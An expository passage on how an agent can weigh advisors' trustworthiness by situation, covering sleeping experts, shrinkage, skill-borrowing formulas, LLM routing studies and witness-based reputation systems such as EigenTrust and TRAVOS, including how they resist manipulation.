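So far, every advisor has had to answer every question. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied experts that can abstain, which they call specialists. A specialist is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep when it does not. One of their examples is sorting news articles by topic, where each specialist makes a prediction only when a particular word or combination of words appears. There may be around 100,000 of these words and combinations, but any one article wakes only a small fraction of the specialists.

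The method uses only the specialists that are awake and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. Suppose advisors A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A abstains. B gives a proposed light setting an 80% chance of clearing the queue, and C gives it 40%. B has 60% of the awake specialists' total weight and C has 40%, so their combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.

If the queue clears, the advisee multiplies each active advisor's weight by the probability that advisor gave and divides the result by 0.64. B's weight rises to 0.375 and C's falls to 0.125. They still add up to 0.5, and A's weight does not change. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), which applies the method to weather forecasts, describes an equivalent procedure that fills in each missing prediction with the weighted average of the others. Filling in 0.64 for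 A would also leave its weight at 0.5.

This scoring also stops advisors from building up trust by answering only easy questions, because an advisor's weight rises only when it does better than the others that answered the same question. If B and C had both said 80%, neither weight would have changed.

Regret needs a new definition because there may be no advisor that answers every question. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that the learner should aim to do as well as each expert on the steps that expert chose. For probability predictions, Freund and colleagues measure loss by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Their result implies that if all *N* specialists start with equal weights, the learner's total loss over the rounds when a specialist is awake exceeds that specialist's loss by at most ln *N*, which is about 4.6 for 100 specialists.

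To make trust specific to a situation, the advisee can represent each pair of advisor and situation as a specialist that is awake only in that situation. With 4 advisors and 10 situations, this gives 40 specialists. It can also add one specialist per advisor that is always awake, to represent global trust. The advisee's loss is then at most 3.8 more than that of the best single advisor and at most 15 more than that of the best rule for choosing an advisor in each situation. The first limit would be 1.4 if the advisee used only global trust, and the second would be 14 if it used only separate records for each situation. With a small increase in these limits, the advisee can therefore avoid deciding in advance whether the best advisor changes with the situation.

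An advisee can also use specialists when it sees only the result of the action it took. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) adapts Exp4 to this case and obtains regret bounds of the same order as when every advisor always answers.

The main difficulty is deciding when each specialist should be awake. If advisors decide for themselves, the method depends on accurate self-assessment. An advisor that answers every question never sleeps, so it keeps the weight it earned on quiet roads when it gives advice in a traffic jam. The advisee can prevent this by using separate specialists for each situation and choosing which to wake, but it must not leave the right one asleep. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* shows that the method's guarantee extends to cases where the best expert keeps changing, provided that the best expert is always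 awake.

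## How much evidence to borrow from other situations

An advisee that has tried an advisor 20 times in light traffic and twice in heavy traffic can estimate how often the advisor's heavy-traffic advice succeeds from the two heavy-traffic results alone or from all 22 results. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate for advisors A and B from the previous section, whose heavy-traffic advice succeeds 30% and 80% of the time, respectively.

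| Advisor | Error using 2 results | Error using all 22 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.21 |

An estimate from two results is noisy, because it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Counting all 22 removes most of the noise but adds bias, since the estimate then mainly measures light-traffic advice. A specializes in light traffic, and its combined record averages 85%, so the advisee would do better with the two relevant results. B's two success rates are closer together, so the advisee would do better with all 22. But the advisee doesn't know in advance which kind of advisor it has. Borrowing is a compromise in which the advisee uses the evidence from other situations but gives it less weight.

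### Shrinkage

Statisticians call the basic method shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate part of the way towards a steadier one:

estimate = *w* × (success rate in this situation) + (1 − *w*) × (overall success rate)

The best weight depends on two variances. One is the variance *v* of the success rate in this situation, which comes from luck and falls as results accumulate. The other is *d*², which measures how much the advisor's true success rate varies between situations. If the advisee knows the overall rate accurately, the weight with the lowest expected squared error is

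*w* = *d*² / (*d*² + *v*)

Borrowing is less useful when an advisor is specialised or when evidence from the situation itself is plentiful. Suppose an advisor's true rates in particular situations typically differ from its overall rate by 0.2, so *d*² is 0.04. If the advisor is right about half the time, two results from one situation have a variance of 0.125, and *w* is 0.24. The advisee should therefore take about three quarters of its estimate from the overall record. With 20 results *w* rises to 0.76, and with 200 it rises to 0.97. If the true rates differed by only 0.05, *w* would be 0.17 after 20 results.

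An advisee can estimate *d* from the records of many advisors. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews a famous result of this kind and uses it to predict baseball batting averages. James and Stein had shown in 1961 that shrinking a group of three or more estimates gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving each one alone, whatever the true values are. Some individual estimates can still get worse, and those for specialists are the most likely to, because shrinkage pulls an unusually good record towards the average. An advisee could therefore have more accurate estimates overall and still choose the wrong advisor for a jam.

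Trust researchers have used related methods for years. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes HABIT, a two-level model. One level predicts how an agent will behave towards a particular partner, and the other describes that agent's general reputation.

### A formula for borrowing between skills

Xia and Wang studied how much to borrow when the situations are skills, such as making payments or sending messages. Their agents carry out tasks instead of giving advice, but a system that has to choose one faces the same problem as an advisee choosing an advisor. They estimate an agent's quality on skill *k* as

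Σ *W*(*k*,*k′*) *n*(*k′*) *o*(*k′*) / Σ *W*(*k*,*k′*) *n*(*k′*)

Both sums run over all skills *k′*. The agent has made *n*(*k′*) attempts at skill *k′*, with an average score of *o*(*k′*). *W*(*k*,*k′*) is the weight of that evidence, which is 1 when *k′* = *k*.

Suppose an agent has 2 trials with an average of 0.5 on the target skill and 20 trials with an average of 0.9 on a related one. Without borrowing, the estimate is 0.50. With a weight of 0.1, the 20 related trials count as 2, and the estimate is

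(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.70

With a weight of 1 for every skill, which amounts to global trust, it is 19 / 22 = 0.86.

The weights can be fixed in advance or learned. In the fixed version, the designer sorts the skills into related groups and gives all evidence borrowed within a group the same weight, β. In the adaptive version, the weight is β multiplied by the correlation between the two skills, or zero if the correlation is negative. Two skills are positively correlated if the agents that do better than average on one also tend to do better than average on the other.

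The formula borrows raw scores, so an easy skill raises the estimate for a hard one, and this correlation does not correct that. Suppose every agent scores 0.5 on the target skill and 0.9 on the related one. The agent above, with 2 target trials, gets an estimate of 0.70. An equally good agent with 20 target trials gets 0.54, and ranks lower only because it has more direct evidence. Borrowing the difference between an agent's score and the average for that skill would avoid this error.

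### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang first tested the formula in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills in two related pairs. They measured regret as the average gap between the true ability of the best agent for a skill and that of the agent chosen for it. When the agents differed strongly and had one trial per skill, borrowing within each pair gave a regret of 0.107, against 0.176 for separate records. The difference disappeared as trials accumulated. When the agents were very similar, a single record per agent was good enough.

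Most of the benefit came from a small amount of borrowing. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 reduced regret from 0.160 to 0.109, and higher values brought little further improvement. The benefit also depended on the skills being related. When they were uncorrelated, fixed weights did slightly worse than the best alternative, by 0.018. Adaptive weights avoided this loss because they fell towards zero when the data showed no correlation.

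Xia and Wang propose a test of whether real agents differ enough for any of this to matter, using only existing records. It compares the average scores from using the best single agent, the best agent for each skill, and the best agent for each task. The last score is an upper limit, since nobody can know before a task which agent will do best on it. A pool of agents passes if choosing by skill gains at least 0.03 over the best single agent, choosing by task gains at least 0.05, and different skills have different best agents.

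They applied it to the published results of 14 agents on 168 AppWorld tasks, using the main app in each task as the skill.

| Choice of agent | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single agent | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The pool passed, raising the average score by 0.041. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain fell to 0.010 and the pool failed. The ceiling on the harder set was still 0.25 above the best single agent, but dividing the tasks by main app captured almost none of that gap.

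### How much of the gain is luck

The test uses the same results to choose the best agents and to score them, so part of the gain may be luck. Suppose 14 agents each had a 50% chance of completing any task, and each attempted 24 tasks in each of seven apps. The best record in each app would average about 67%, while the best overall record would be about 57%. The test would show a gain of about 0.11, and different apps would have different top agents, even though all the agents were equally good. Luck probably adds less in AppWorld because all the agents attempted the same tasks, and they tend to find the same ones hard. But the measured gain in completed tasks was only 0.054, about half the gain from luck in this example.

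The pattern across the five sets of tasks that Xia and Wang examined also fits this explanation.

| Tasks | Trials per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |
| Standard set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard set, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard set, difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |

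They attribute the larger gains to lower correlation, which would mean the agents were more specialised. However, the sets with larger gains also have fewer trials, which makes lucky winners more common and adds noise that lowers the measured correlation. Both columns could therefore change without any difference in specialisation. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

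*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives confidence intervals that remain valid after this kind of selection because they allow for error in every candidate's score, not just the winner's. On one set of 300 science questions, the best of eight models for each question beat the best single model by 0.097. The ordinary 95% interval for this gap was 0.066 to 0.136, and the corrected one was 0.016 to 0.181. The paper's method for task labels would need 98 intervals for AppWorld, one for each pair of agent and app. With only 168 tasks, the resulting interval would be far too wide to confirm a gain of 0.05.

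The ceiling of 0.933 is also too high. If 14 agents each completed a task by a coin flip, at least one would almost always succeed, but no method of choosing an agent in advance could do better than 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 21 language models and ten attempts at each question, and found that it inflated estimates of the ceiling by up to 8.7%. More attempts reduce the inflation, but the AppWorld comparison had only one result per agent and task.

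### How one success elsewhere can set the whole estimate

Borrowing lets an agent earn trust in a skill it has never shown. Suppose an agent has no trials on phone tasks but has succeeded at one note-taking task. With a borrowing weight of 0.1, its estimate for phone tasks is

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the estimate equals the agent's score on the other skill. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, as would 24 successes instead of one. An agent with a perfect score on the other skill therefore ranks ahead of an agent that has completed 23 of 24 phone tasks.

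This brings back the traffic-light failure, even though the advisee keeps a separate record for each situation. The failure can happen without an attacker, because an honest agent with one lucky success would get the same estimate.

Xia and Wang added an attacker to the AppWorld pool with a perfect record on note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The two skills had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing evidence between them looked legitimate, and the pool passed their test for this pair with a gain of 0.19. The attacker won every phone task, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The 0.94 must be the loss on phone tasks alone, because the best agents for each skill averaged only 0.784 over all the tasks, so even an agent that scored nothing could not lose more than that on average. They report that the attack worked at weights of 0.05 and above. Under the formula, any positive weight would work,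 so 0.05 was probably the smallest they tried.

The attacker also distorted the test. Its perfect note-taking record made it look like the best single agent, so choosing by skill seemed to lose 0.06 instead of gaining 0.19. A designer who trusted that result would have gone back to global trust and given the attacker even more tasks.

Most of the obvious defences failed. Limiting the number of note-taking trials an agent could accumulate did not help, because one trial was enough for the attack to work. Capping the borrowed evidence failed for the same reason as lowering its weight. The adaptive weights, which had prevented harmful borrowing in the simulation, did not stop the attack because the two skills were correlated among honest agents. A rule that flagged agents with perfect records on other skills but no record on the target skill caught every attacker, but it did not affect which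 agent the system chose.

### Refusing to borrow without direct evidence

The successful defence was to ignore evidence from other skills until an agent had attempted the target skill at least once. This brought regret back to 0 and restored the test's result of 0.19.

An attacker can get past the rule by attempting one phone task and failing. Its estimate is then no longer perfect, but it can raise it with easy successes. With 64 note-taking successes and a weight of 0.1, it is

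(0 + 6.4) / (1 + 6.4) = 0.86

This was enough to win the phone tasks again. With two or more failures, the attacker did not win within 64 successes, the most that Xia and Wang tested. But the estimate depends only on the ratio of successes to failures, so by the formula 128 successes would make up for two failures. Whether needing 64 easy successes for each failure deters an attacker depends on how much effort the easy tasks take and how much the attacker can gain before its failures on real phone tasks lower its estimate.

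An agent can gain trust more easily through luck. If it succeeds at its first phone task, its estimate from direct evidence alone is 1, and a perfect record in other situations keeps it there. The rule cannot prevent this because the formula ignores how little evidence an average is based on.

The rule also hurts honest newcomers. An agent with 20 trials at 0.9 on a related skill gets no credit for them until it has tried the target skill. If the system always chooses the agent with the highest estimate, the newcomer may never get that first trial. The AppWorld test could not measure this harm, because all 14 honest agents had attempted every skill. The rule also removes borrowing when an advisee has the least other evidence to go on.

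A designer can reserve some low-stakes tasks for newcomers and start borrowing evidence after the first result. If the agent with the good related record then fails its first attempt, its estimate with a weight of 0.1 is 1.8 / 3 = 0.60 instead of 0, so one unlucky failure does not rule it out. A designer can also borrow evidence from other agents. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) proposes judging a newcomer by the past behaviour of agents with similar profiles. However, an attacker can imitate a profile, and an honest newcomer may behave differently from agents with similar profiles.

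### CADMAS-CTX and the penalty for uncertainty

Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, deals with thin evidence by lowering the score of any agent whose record is short. The system keeps a Beta record of successes and failures for each agent, skill and context. A context combines a task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on one another and whether it needs tools. This allows 12 contexts per skill, though most tasks in the experiments fell into three or four. The system then ranks the agents by

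score = estimated success rate − 0.5 × standard deviation

Suppose one agent has succeeded in all 3 of its attempts in a context and another in 16 of 20. Starting from a uniform prior, their estimated success rates are 0.80 and 0.77, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.09. After the penalty for uncertainty, the scores are 0.72 and 0.73, so the second agent ranks slightly higher. An agent passes a task to another only if the other's score is at least 0.05 higher than its own.

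When an agent has no results in a context, the system borrows from a neighbouring context of the same skill, but the borrowed evidence counts for no more than about two trials. If the agent's success rates in the two contexts differ by 0.5, the error due to borrowing is at most 0.5 at first. This limit falls to 0.25 after two direct results and 0.05 after 18.

A limit like this works only if the record contains some starting evidence. With a uniform prior, which counts as one success and one failure, two borrowed successes give an estimate of 3 / 4 = 0.75. In Xia and Wang's formula, which has no starting evidence, the same two successes would give 1. The penalty reduces the newcomer's 0.75 to a score of 0.65. That is too low to displace an agent with 22 successes in 24 attempts, which scores 0.85, but high enough to displace one with 15 in 24, which scores 0.57. The limit protects strong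 agents from false newcomers and still gives honest newcomers a chance against weak agents.

Qiao's system, however, builds the starting evidence from the agent's own claim about its ability instead of using a uniform prior. An agent that claims a success rate of 100% starts with successes and no failures, so its estimate is 1 and its standard deviation is 0. This removes the penalty for uncertainty that should hold back an untested agent. Failures soon correct the claim, but the agent can make a new one in every context. Qiao assumes that agents cooperate and don't manipulate their scores.

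The penalty can also keep a good agent out permanently. Suppose a familiar agent succeeds 60% of the time and an untested one would succeed 90% of the time. With a uniform prior, the untested agent scores 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.36, so it never gets a task or the results that would raise its score. The system loses 0.3 successes per task for as long as it runs. Qiao argues that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, but the standard proofs of this apply to rules that add a bonus for uncertainty, so that little-tested agents keep getting tasks, and do not cover a rule that subtracts a penalty.

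### Results on GAIA and SWE-bench Lite

Qiao tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. The team was a web searcher, a programmer and a generalist, all built on GPT-4o, and the contexts were the benchmark's three difficulty levels. The system answered 44.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for a version with one record per agent and skill. The two scored almost the same on the easiest level, at 48.5% and 48.2%, but 18.0% and 5.1% on the hardest. According to Qiao, the version without contexts kept choosing the programmer for hard questions because it had done well on easy ones. Dividing the questions into 12 contexts instead of three lowered the score to 39.5%, which removed most of the gain.

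The overall GAIA figures are inconsistent with the stated question counts of 54, 25 and 86 for the three levels. Even if the system had answered every middle-level question correctly, its overall score would have been 40.4%, not 44.2%. Swapping the last two counts would make 44.2% possible, but the system would then have done slightly better on the middle level than on the easiest one.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from software projects, the team had two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one designed for quick local edits and the other for work across a whole project. The system sorted the problems into isolated ones and ones with chained dependencies.

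| Method | All problems solved | Isolated | Chained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One record per agent and skill | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate records by context | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate records and penalty | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came from chained problems, where the version with one record had relied too much on the quick editor. Separate records account for 4.2 points of the overall gain and the penalty for another 4.9. These figures are doubtful too, because no single division of the problems into isolated and chained produces both the first and last overall rates. With the stated division of about 185 and 115, the three rates would be 23.0%, 27.2% and 30.2%, a total gain of about 7 points instead of 9.

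The system labelled about 85% of problems correctly. When Qiao lowered this accuracy to 70%, the system still solved 29.5% of the problems. At 50%, no better than guessing between two labels, it solved 21.8%, about the same as with one record. The benefit of situation-specific trust therefore depends on how well the advisee can recognise the situation.

### How much choosing by situation gains

The two papers report similar figures for the share of tasks completed but describe their results very differently. Xia and Wang call the gain on AppWorld small and expect choosing by skill to help only under certain conditions. Qiao concludes that a static record leads to substantial errors and that contexts can greatly improve a team. The table adds a third comparison, from Lee's *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026).

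| Comparison | Without situations | With situations | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Xia and Wang, standard AppWorld tasks | 48.8% | 54.2% | 5.4 |
| Qiao, GAIA, including the penalty | 38.1% | 44.2% | 6.1 |
| Qiao, SWE-bench Lite, without the penalty | 22.3% | 26.5% | 4.2 |
| Lee, seven types of task | 83.3% | 90.5% | 7.1 |

The comparisons measure different things. Xia and Wang chose agents in hindsight from complete records, so their gain includes agents that won by luck but excludes mistakes made while learning. Qiao's system had to learn as it went, and so did the version it beat. That version may have been a weak baseline, because Qiao does not report how the best single agent would have done on either benchmark. If the project-wide agent alone could solve most of the chained problems that the full system solved, a better global record would have produced part of the gain. Qiao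 also built agents to specialise, while the AppWorld agents were general-purpose.

All the agents in those two studies used models that are now old. Lee tested 14 models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice, and a question counted as correct only if both answers were right. The best single model got 245 questions right. Using the best model for each type of task raised that to 266, and choosing the best model for each question would have raised it to 274. Choosing by type of task therefore gained 21 of the 29 possible extra correct answers. Dividing each type by language as well tripled the number of situations but gained only two more correct answers.

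Lee also chose and scored the models on the same questions. Repeating the test with identical settings changed 5.37% of the individual scores. The best single model was only one question ahead of the next, and five different models came first under at least one of ten scoring rules. An advisee with global trust would have struggled to choose one, though it would have lost little by choosing any of the leaders.

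In a larger comparison, *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of choosing a model, using 33 models and 21 datasets. On the smaller models, the leading methods performed about equally well, and nearly as well as using the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may come from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and programming. Several methods failed to beat the best single model.

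Shihab and colleagues looked for finer differences by choosing a model for each question within a single benchmark. They tested their methods on questions not used to choose or train them. The best method beat the best single model by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on four benchmarks, but none of these gains was clearly above zero after correction for selection.

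## How to use what other agents say about an advisor

An advisee with only two results from advisor A in heavy traffic can ask other agents that have followed A's advice in the same conditions. With two results, its estimate of A's success rate has a typical error of 0.32. Another 20 honestly reported results from heavy traffic would cut the error to 0.10, without the bias that comes from using light-traffic evidence. The agents that report these results are called witnesses, and A's reputation is based on their reports.

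Reports are most useful to an advisee that is new or rarely meets the advisor. An advisee with plenty of its own results gains little from a report and may be misled by it. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust system for open networks whose agents have different owners, turns this into a rule. The advisee keeps a Beta record of each advisor's successes and failures, and calculates the probability that the true success rate lies within a set margin of its estimate. It asks other agents for reports only if this probability is below a threshold. With a margin of 0.2, the probability is 40% for an untried advisor and 86% for one with 6 successes in 8 attempts. If the threshold were 80%, the advisee would ask about the first advisor but not the second.

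Either a central service or the advisee itself can collect the reports. Regan, Cohen and Poupart point out in *The Advisor-POMDP* that every agent has to trust a central service, and that the service cannot easily check the feedback because it takes no part in the interactions being reported. A central record, such as the shared leaderboard in peer learning, also gives every agent the same answer. An advisee that collects reports itself can decide how many it needs and how much to believe each witness.

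### Adding up reports

The simplest design treats other agents' results as if they were the advisee's own. In Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, each witness reports an amount of positive feedback *r* and negative feedback *s*. The amounts need not be whole numbers, so a partly satisfactory result can add 0.5 to each. The system adds up all the *r* values and all the *s* values. The advisor's reputation then follows from the same formula as an advisee's own Beta record:

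(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose one witness reports 8 successes and 2 failures, and another reports 1 success and 4 failures. The totals are 9 and 6, which give a reputation of (9 + 1)/(9 + 6 + 2), or 0.59. Averaging the two witnesses' separate estimates would give 0.52. Adding the counts gives more weight to the witness with more experience, but it is correct only if the reports are independent. If one witness repeats what it heard from another, the system counts the same results twice.

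Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of reports from agents with a poor reputation. If the witness has positive feedback *R* and negative feedback *S*, its report counts as

successes = 2*Rr* / [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*]

failures = 2*Rs* / [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*]

If a witness has 8 positive ratings (*R*) and 2 negative ones (*S*), its report of 8 successes and 2 failures counts as 2 successes and 0.5 failures. If the witness multiplied both numbers in the report by 100, they would count as 3.2 and 0.8. The total weight of a report cannot exceed 2*R*/(*S* + 2), which is 4 for this witness. For a witness with 1,000 positive ratings and no negative ones, the limit is 1,000.

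REGRET, which Sabater and Sierra introduced in 2001, adds information that bare counts leave out. It keeps separate reputations for different aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as the price and quality of what it sells, and combines them according to what the asking agent cares about. An agent can also use what it knows about a group to help judge a member it has never met. A later version considers how the witness is related to the agent it describes, so a close partner's praise carries less weight.

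FIRE, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, combines four sources of evidence: direct experience, witness reports, rules about roles (such as expecting good service from an agent with the same owner) and references. An agent collects references from its past partners and shows them to newcomers, which helps when an advisee cannot find witnesses. But the agent can choose which references to show. An advisor with 8 successes and 8 failures deserves an estimate of 0.50 but would get 0.90 if it showed only the successes. The original version of FIRE also assumed that witnesses were honest.

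### Weighting witnesses by their own standing

If a system weights a witness's reports by the witness's reputation, it must first compute that reputation, which also depends on reports. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina solve for all the reputations at once in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which computers called peers download files from one another and malicious peers distribute fake files.

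Each peer *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer *j* from its satisfactory ones, replaces any negative result with zero, and divides by the total over all peers. The result, *c*(*i*,*j*), is the share of its trust that *i* gives to *j*. The shares add up to 1, so a peer cannot give its friends unlimited scores. The price is that a peer with a bad record gets the same zero as a stranger. The system then updates every peer's global trust *t* repeatedly until the values settle:

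*t*(*j*) ← (1 − *a*) Σ *t*(*i*) *c*(*i*,*j*) + *a* *p*(*j*)

The sum gives more weight to the opinions of peers that are themselves trusted. The last term gives a fixed share of trust, *a*, to a few peers that the designer trusts from the start. A peer that has rated nobody passes its trust to these pre-trusted peers. In a simulation of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

A small network shows why the last term matters. Suppose A and B are honest, and only A is pre-trusted. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 90% to A and 10% to M, a malicious peer that once sent it a good file. M and its accomplice N give all their trust to each other. If *a* is 0, some trust passes from B to M in every round and never comes back, so M and N end up with all of it. If *a* is 0.2, their combined share settles at 15%.

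Kamvar and colleagues simulated malicious peers with several strategies. When 40% of the peers were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake without the system and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes alone would have made 5% of downloads fake. Malicious peers did the most damage when they sent good files half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28% even with the system.

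### Good advisors and good witnesses

Giving good advice and reporting accurately on other advisors are different abilities, although EigenTrust assumes that peers that provide honest files also tend to be honest about other peers. An excellent traffic controller may rarely ask for help and so know little about other advisors, while a poor one may have consulted all of them and kept accurate records. A good advisor may also have a motive to understate the quality of its rivals.

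Kamvar and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this difference. Some malicious peers, called spies, sent only good files and used the trust they earned to recommend accomplices that sent fakes. With about 500 good uploads, this attack led to about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads when every malicious peer sent a mixture of good files and fakes. The spies' own dealings never exposed them because their files were good, but a system that checked whether their recommendations came true could have caught them.

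The discounting formula in the Beta system would work with a record of a witness's reports, and its definition refers to one agent's opinion of another's advice about a third. But in the complete framework, a central service weights each agent's feedback by the reputation that agent has earned in ordinary transactions, so a spy would pass as a reliable witness there too.

### Checking a witness against later experience

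TRAVOS records each witness's past reports and what the advisee experienced afterwards. If a witness reports that an advisor had 8 successes and 2 failures, TRAVOS first converts the report into a Beta distribution with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of 0.12.

The advisee then looks up earlier cases in which this witness gave a similar report. TRAVOS divides the possible estimates into bands, for example five of equal width, and treats all reports in a band as alike. Here the band runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose the advisee consulted the advisors that the witness had placed in this band, and their advice succeeded 7 times out of 10. These results give the distribution Beta(8, 4). The witness's accuracy, ρ, is the share of that distribution inside the band, which is 0.54. The success rate agrees well with the reports, but ten results leave a lot of doubt. With 70 successes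 in 100, ρ would be 0.97.

Next, the advisee moves the report towards the uniform distribution, which represents knowing nothing and has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.636

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (0.120 − 0.289) = 0.197

Finally, it converts the adjusted mean *E* and deviation σ back into counts:

*k* = *E*(1 − *E*)/σ² − 1

successes = *Ek* − 1

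failures = (1 − *E*)*k* − 1

In this case *k* is 4.96, so the report of 8 successes and 2 failures counts as 2.15 successes and 0.81 failures. If the advisee has seen the advisor succeed once and fail twice, its own estimate is 0.40. The unadjusted report would raise this to 0.67, while the adjusted report raises it to 0.52.

A new witness has no past reports to check, so its accuracy starts at 0.2, the width of one band. The same report from it would count as 0.54 successes and 0.26 failures. A witness whose earlier reports in this band had been followed by only 2 successes in 10 would have an accuracy of 0.006, and its report would have almost no effect.

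Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with an extended version of the Beta system that ignored reports far from the average. An advisee with no experience of its own used 20 witnesses to estimate the success rates of 101 agents, which ranged from 0 to 1. Liars reported the opposite of the truth, turning a rate of 0.9 into 0.1. In groups that included liars, TRAVOS's average error was never higher than the Beta system's, and it fell as the advisee gained experience with the witnesses, which the Beta system did not learn from. The Beta system did slightly better only when every witness made random errors and the advisee had checked each one fewer than ten times. Random errors tend to cancel out, so discarding the extreme reports worked well.

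Ignoring outliers requires an honest majority, which may not exist. Teacy and colleagues point out that if no honest agent has met an advisor, only agents with a reason to lie will have an opinion of it. TRAVOS does not need an honest majority, but it does need enough earlier interactions with each witness. When half the witnesses lied and the advisee had only ten earlier interactions with each, using reports could make TRAVOS's estimates temporarily worse than using the advisee's own experience alone. With 20 interactions, this problem disappeared.

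### Learning what a biased report means

When every witness lied, TRAVOS did worse than an advisee that guessed 0.5 for everyone. TRAVOS learns to ignore such reports, but it could reverse them instead, as signed trust reverses the advice of an advisor that is reliably wrong.

BLADE (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) uses such reports by learning how each witness's ratings relate to the qualities that the advisee later observes. In the example above, a witness's favourable reports were followed by 2 successes in 10. TRAVOS discards the next favourable report, but an advisee that had learned what it means would instead estimate the advisor's success rate at about 3/12, or 0.25. The same approach can correct for a witness that is merely strict, such as one that never rates anyone above 0.6.

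This method requires the witness to be consistent and the advisee to have its own experience with enough of the advisors the witness has rated. A witness that knows how the advisee interprets its reports can also manipulate it by lying consistently and then telling the truth once, so that the advisee believes the opposite.

### When a true report misleads

According to Teacy and colleagues, a witness's report is as good as the advisee's own experience when the witness tells the truth and the advisor treats both agents the same way. They add that the two agents must also agree on what counts as a success. A truthful report can still fail either of the last two conditions.

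Suppose a witness at a quiet crossing has followed A's advice 20 times in light traffic and succeeded 18 times. It reports an estimate of 0.86. An advisee in a traffic jam who relied on this estimate would succeed 30% of the time, so the original traffic-light failure can also happen through a witness's report.

Discounting the witness does not solve the problem. Suppose the advisee follows A in its usual mix of 80% light and 20% heavy traffic, and succeeds 780 times in 1,000. The witness's report falls in the band from 0.8 to 1, but the advisee's success rate of 0.78 is just below it. If A was the only advisor that the witness placed in this band, TRAVOS would give the witness an accuracy of about 0.06. The advisee would then largely ignore the witness's favourable reports, although they are all true and would be useful in light traffic. Keeping a separate accuracy for each witness and situation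 would avoid this, but it would spread the evidence about witnesses as thinly as the evidence about advisors.

A witness's accurate report can also mislead an advisee with different goals or skill, because the advisee will not have the same experience. The witness may count advice as successful if it shortens the average wait, while the advisee needs to keep a lane clear for ambulances. An expert witness may do well with a bold suggestion that leaves a novice in trouble.

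To support situation-specific trust, a witness's report should therefore describe the situation in which the advisor was consulted, the number of successes and failures there, and what the witness counted as a success. It should also include dates, because an advisor that is still learning may have changed. The report should separate the witness's own results from what it heard elsewhere, so that the advisee does not count the same results twice. If agents form their own clusters of states, a cluster's name means nothing to another agent, so the witness has to describe the states themselves.

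The Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, which researchers used for three international competitions between 2006 and 2008, had a simple version of such reports. *Modeling ART as a probabilistic planning problem with rewards* (Carbo and Molina, 2010) describes how the testbed's agents estimated the value of paintings and differed in how well they knew each artistic era. An agent could pay another for its opinion of a painting, and could also pay for information about a third agent's expertise in a particular era. The game thus treated advice and witness reports as separate services. It also tied each report about expertise to a situation, which was easy because all the agents used the same list of eras.

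### Lying and collusion

A witness may have reason to exaggerate a partner's quality or understate a competitor's. It may also report carelessly, because an accurate report takes effort and mainly benefits someone else.

In 2000, Biswas, Sen and Debnath studied lying witnesses among agents that help one another when they expect help in return. These agents can share opinions to identify selfish agents that take help without giving any, but the selfish agents can also spread false opinions, alone or together. The researchers therefore had each agent learn from experience whose opinions to believe, an early form of the idea behind TRAVOS.

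Another approach is to pay for honest reports. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, study payments that depend on how different buyers' reports relate to each other. If two buyers deal with the same seller, one buyer's experience helps predict what the other will report. Suitable payments can therefore make honesty the most profitable choice, even if nobody can check what happened. However, buyers can also coordinate their lies, so the payments must be designed to resist collusion.

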